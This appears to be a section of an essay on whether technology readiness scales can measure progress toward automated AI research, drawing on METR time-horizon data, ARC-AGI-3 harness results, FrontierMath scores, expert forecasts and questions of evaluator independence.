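A readiness scale could grade progress toward a single target. Automated AI research is a sensible choice, since OpenAI has set itself a date for it and success might speed up the rest of AI development, but it still covers many kinds of work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

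The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing such code, the agents would succeed at 68 per cent of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed at 36 per cent, with no change in ability.

Assessors can solve this by writing down exactly which research tasks they mean, but the target is then narrower than AGI. Some people treat automated research as a stand-in for AGI because they forecast that one will lead quickly to the other. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's recent study of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for their experiments.

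### Listing the missing parts

Nobody has a full product breakdown of the kind NASA recommends for an automated AI researcher, let alone for AGI. Some researchers expect larger and better-trained versions of today's models to be enough for AGI, while others think the field needs at least one new idea. If the second group is right, nobody has yet identified the most important critical technology, so assessors cannot apply the weakest-link rule to it.

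Experts could still map what they expect to need. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose asking experts which milestones lie on the way to an important development in AI, then drawing arrows from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone that leads to many others is a good "canary", because reaching it would be an early warning. They illustrate the method with harms from language models and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

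Experts drawing such a map for automated research might think that better long-term memory would help AI run projects for months and learn from failed experiments, and that these two abilities would help it choose good research questions. A sudden improvement in memory would then suggest that all three of these other milestones were closer. Memory would have no special importance in an ordinary list of requirements.

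The map is better than a list, but experts can only include milestones they have thought of. Hardly anyone in 1961 would have listed Apollo's cabin atmosphere as a milestone, yet it contributed to the programme's worst accident. The arrows also record experts' beliefs rather than test results. Assessors could assign readiness levels to the parts on such a map, but they would have no basis for assigning one to the whole system.

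### Tests that resemble the use

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest test, shows how much a score can depend on how the test is run. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, plan and work out the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model remembers between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

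| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already shown how much the harness matters.

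Assessors can deal with this by treating the harness as part of the system. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and OpenAI's is better for testing what its model can do with the features built for it. Either is a fair test if the assessor states which harness was used.

The objection that the games are unlike most work is harder to answer. Their rules are fixed and their goals are definite, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when run in OpenAI's harness.

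METR has tried tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are not much evidence, but they show that assessors can set tasks closer to real research than a puzzle game is.

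Such tests are expensive because people have to attempt the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Developers may have released several new models by the time the results are ready.

### Stages in order

AI systems don't always acquire abilities in the order a readiness scale lists them, and a newer model isn't always further along. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression.

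Developers also discover many of a model's uses only after they have trained it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities in the company's coming models. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If nobody knew before release that a function existed, an assessor cannot check whether it had passed its laboratory tests by then.

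A defender of the scale can reply that readiness levels rank evidence rather than abilities. For any one function, assessors can require a laboratory test, then a test on realistic data, then a supervised trial and finally unsupervised use. If a company releases its product before completing the earlier tests, assessors can withhold the higher levels until it has done them. This reply works for a single function, such as monitoring training runs, but it does not produce one sequence of stages for general intelligence.

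### How much time a stage leaves

A low score can reveal little about how long progress will take. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report. An assessor could correctly have given AI a low rating for research mathematics in 2025, but it would have been a mistake to infer a long wait from that rating.

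The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original set of 50 with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. If errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to score on, a result of 5 per cent overall would mean about 9 per cent on the valid problems.

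By contrast, some of the fusion issues rated low in 2008 are still unsolved. A forecaster needs to know how fast a field is advancing, as well as its current level, to tell the two cases apart. Several organisations have therefore tried to measure the rate of AI progress directly.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

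chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably do anything a person can do in 16 hours.

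METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. In March 2026, it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

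| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 10 months |
| 4 months | Later estimates | 14 months |
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | 22 months |

These dates all fall within a year of one another, so the measure seems to offer what the ladders lack, but METR's latest estimates are the least reliable. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

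If all 31 long tasks take a person 16 hours and β is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 29 hours for a model that completes 20 of them and 46 hours for one that completes 23. That 17-hour difference comes from only three tasks, and a confusing instruction or a scoring fault could decide the result on some of them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. Newsroom America reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, but they don't settle how much we can infer about the rest of research from success on tasks that a computer can check.

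*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, examined the uncertainty in the times METR recorded for people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, unless METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

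*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The steps between TRLs are also unequal, but METR's data at least let researchers estimate how unequal the steps in time horizon are.

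### From tests to actual work

The more serious doubt is whether the trend applies outside the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

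Part of the gap comes from how people timed the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Removing a factor of ten would still leave estimates three to four times too long. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam replies that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If so, extrapolating from the tests would predict automated research much too early.

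Other measures of rate disagree about whether progress has accelerated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's version of a similar index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be an increase of only about 17 per cent, though the two indexes are not directly comparable.

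Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers.

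Pachocki has proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as another common yardstick. The Free Press Journal reports that on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. Zvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same despite almost three years of progress, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's perplexity quite accurately and still not know what the model would be able to do.

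### Forecasts two decades apart

Forecasts made during 2026 differ by two decades or more. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In autumn 2026 he wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on other forecasts.

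The gap exists partly because the two questions were different. Kokotajlo was predicting the start of an intelligence explosion. The institute asked about a demanding standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. One could consistently expect AI to take over much of AI research in 2027 and still fall short of that standard in some occupations for years. But this would hardly explain a delay of two decades unless the explosion soon stalled.

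The rest of the gap comes from different expectations about the future. People who expect AGI soon tend to assume that the trend in test results will continue and that AI will speed up its own development. Those who expect it later may doubt that success on tests carries over to ordinary work, or expect shortages of computing power or ideas. The institute's survey also came before Astra's release and METR's study of Anthropic.

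Neither side has an impressive forecasting record. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of tasks AI can do in real work by more than a hundredfold. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's researchers didn't expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic. Agreeing on a readiness level for today's systems would not settle this dispute, because the forecasters mostly disagree about what happens next.

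### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no agreed signal would announce AGI. He started from an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent responded when they were with two other people who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that others do too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

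Yudkowsky doesn't expect a clear signal that AGI is close, because experts don't agree on any achievement that would show it. Even the people who build a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. According to MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky warned that people who refuse to act under this uncertainty will act too late to help much, even in the best case.

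Later events mostly fit his prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, art and driving among the once-proposed signs of imminent AGI that AI achieved without persuading most observers. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 didn't persuade its makers, who had said at its launch that such scores would not prove AGI.

One reply is that the observers were right not to react. Playing chess well turned out to require little general intelligence, so chess would have been a false alarm. This reply supports the sceptics' judgement in each past case, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point that people are bad at choosing the signal in advance.

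Another reply is to agree on several warning signs instead of one. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed his own "canaries", including self-driving cars, and argued that there was no need for alarm until these milestones were reached. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, objects that this works only if there is ample time between the warning and AGI. Cremer and Whittlestone's maps face the same difficulty, since their arrows don't show how many years separate one milestone from the next.

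A better reply may be that a warning can be useful without signalling AGI. METR's study persuaded some people who had been sceptical, although many others still disagree. Pachocki has proposed that companies commit not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models well enough. This resembles the Pentagon's milestones, at which an official needs certain evidence before letting a programme continue. Companies could agree on such a limit even if their forecasts for AGI differed by decades, though they would still have to choose it without knowing which abilities models would gain just beyond it.

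### Who does the grading

Most of the detailed evidence about automated research comes from the companies that build the systems. They have reasons to overstate or understate their progress, since a high rating attracts investors and a low one may discourage regulation. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR examined its progress.

AI companies are giving outside evaluators more access but still control it. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers could see METR's conclusions but couldn't check the reasoning behind them. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company covers six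 METR staff. OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluation.

Independence is partly a matter of degree. NASA's reviewers at Goddard work for the same centre as many of the engineers they assess, but they can ask for any test record they need. An AI evaluator from another organisation who needs the company's permission may be less able to challenge a rating. Mother Jones compares the present arrangements unfavourably with the rules for bank examiners. A law could give AI evaluators similar powers, so this premise is easier to satisfy than the ones about missing parts and remaining time.

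### Two worlds with the same systems

Suppose all the practical problems were solved. Governments have agreed on automated AI research as the target, experts have drawn the best map they can, the tests use real research, and independent assessors see all the evidence. Now imagine two worlds whose AI systems are identical today, with the same test results and the same progress in every past year.

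In the first world, developers reach the target in three years just by improving their present methods. In the second, AI also needs a way of learning that nobody has thought of, and researchers take 25 years to find it. That way of learning isn't on the experts' map in either world, because it isn't necessary in the first and nobody knows about it in the second.

Assessors in the two worlds would correctly assign the same levels, because a level depends on what developers have demonstrated, which is the same in both. The time horizons and doubling times are also the same. No scale that uses only this evidence can distinguish the two worlds, however carefully its designers define the levels.

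In practice, people learn more as time passes. Suppose someone considers the two worlds equally likely, and thinks rapid progress has a 90 per cent chance of continuing through any one year in the first world and a 60 per cent chance in the second. If it does continue for a year, the probability of being in the first world rises to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

After a second such year, the probability is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.36), or 69 per cent. Rapid progress is therefore evidence that the target is close, but two good years would still leave almost a one-in-three chance that AI needs the missing idea. The calculation also depends on the figures of 90 and 60 per cent, which are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the true values.

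Averaging the two worlds also gives a poor forecast. If they are equally likely, the average wait is 14 years, but the target doesn't arrive after 14 years in either world. A forecaster would do better to state both possibilities and their probabilities.

In 1961, George Low's committee had better grounds for judging which kind of world it was in, because engineers could use the rocket equation. AI researchers have no equivalent for general intelligence. Until they have one, the thought experiment counts equally against inferring from today's systems that AGI is certainly near and inferring that it must be far away.

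### A claim that assessors can grade

Assessors can still grade a narrow claim about AI, provided it states a system, a function, a standard, the conditions and a date. The example below concerns a hypothetical agent that monitors training runs.

| Part of the claim | Example | Problem if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of a model, with its harness and tools | The same model can score 62.7 or 99.9 per cent |
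| Function | Detects faults in training runs and alerts engineers | Success at monitoring stands in for success at research |
| Standard | Finds 95 per cent of faults, with at most one false alarm a day | The developer decides afterwards what counts as success |
| Conditions | Live runs at one company for 60 days, with no other monitoring | A laboratory result stands in for actual use |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | The rating outlives the model it describes |

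Under the merged scale described earlier, the agent could reach level 5 by meeting the standard on records of the company's past runs, because these are real data from the intended use. It could reach level 7 by meeting the same standard on live runs. For level 9, the company would have to put the agent into regular use, keep monitoring its performance and have a process for updating it. OpenAI's 79 per cent success rate on monitoring tasks is not enough to assign any of these levels, because it comes without a fixed standard for how many faults an agent may miss.

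A manager could use an agent's readiness rating to decide whether to let it watch the company's training runs overnight. The rating would not apply at another company with different equipment, or once the agent had permission to stop a run by itself. If the developer replaced the model, the agent would have to pass the tests again.
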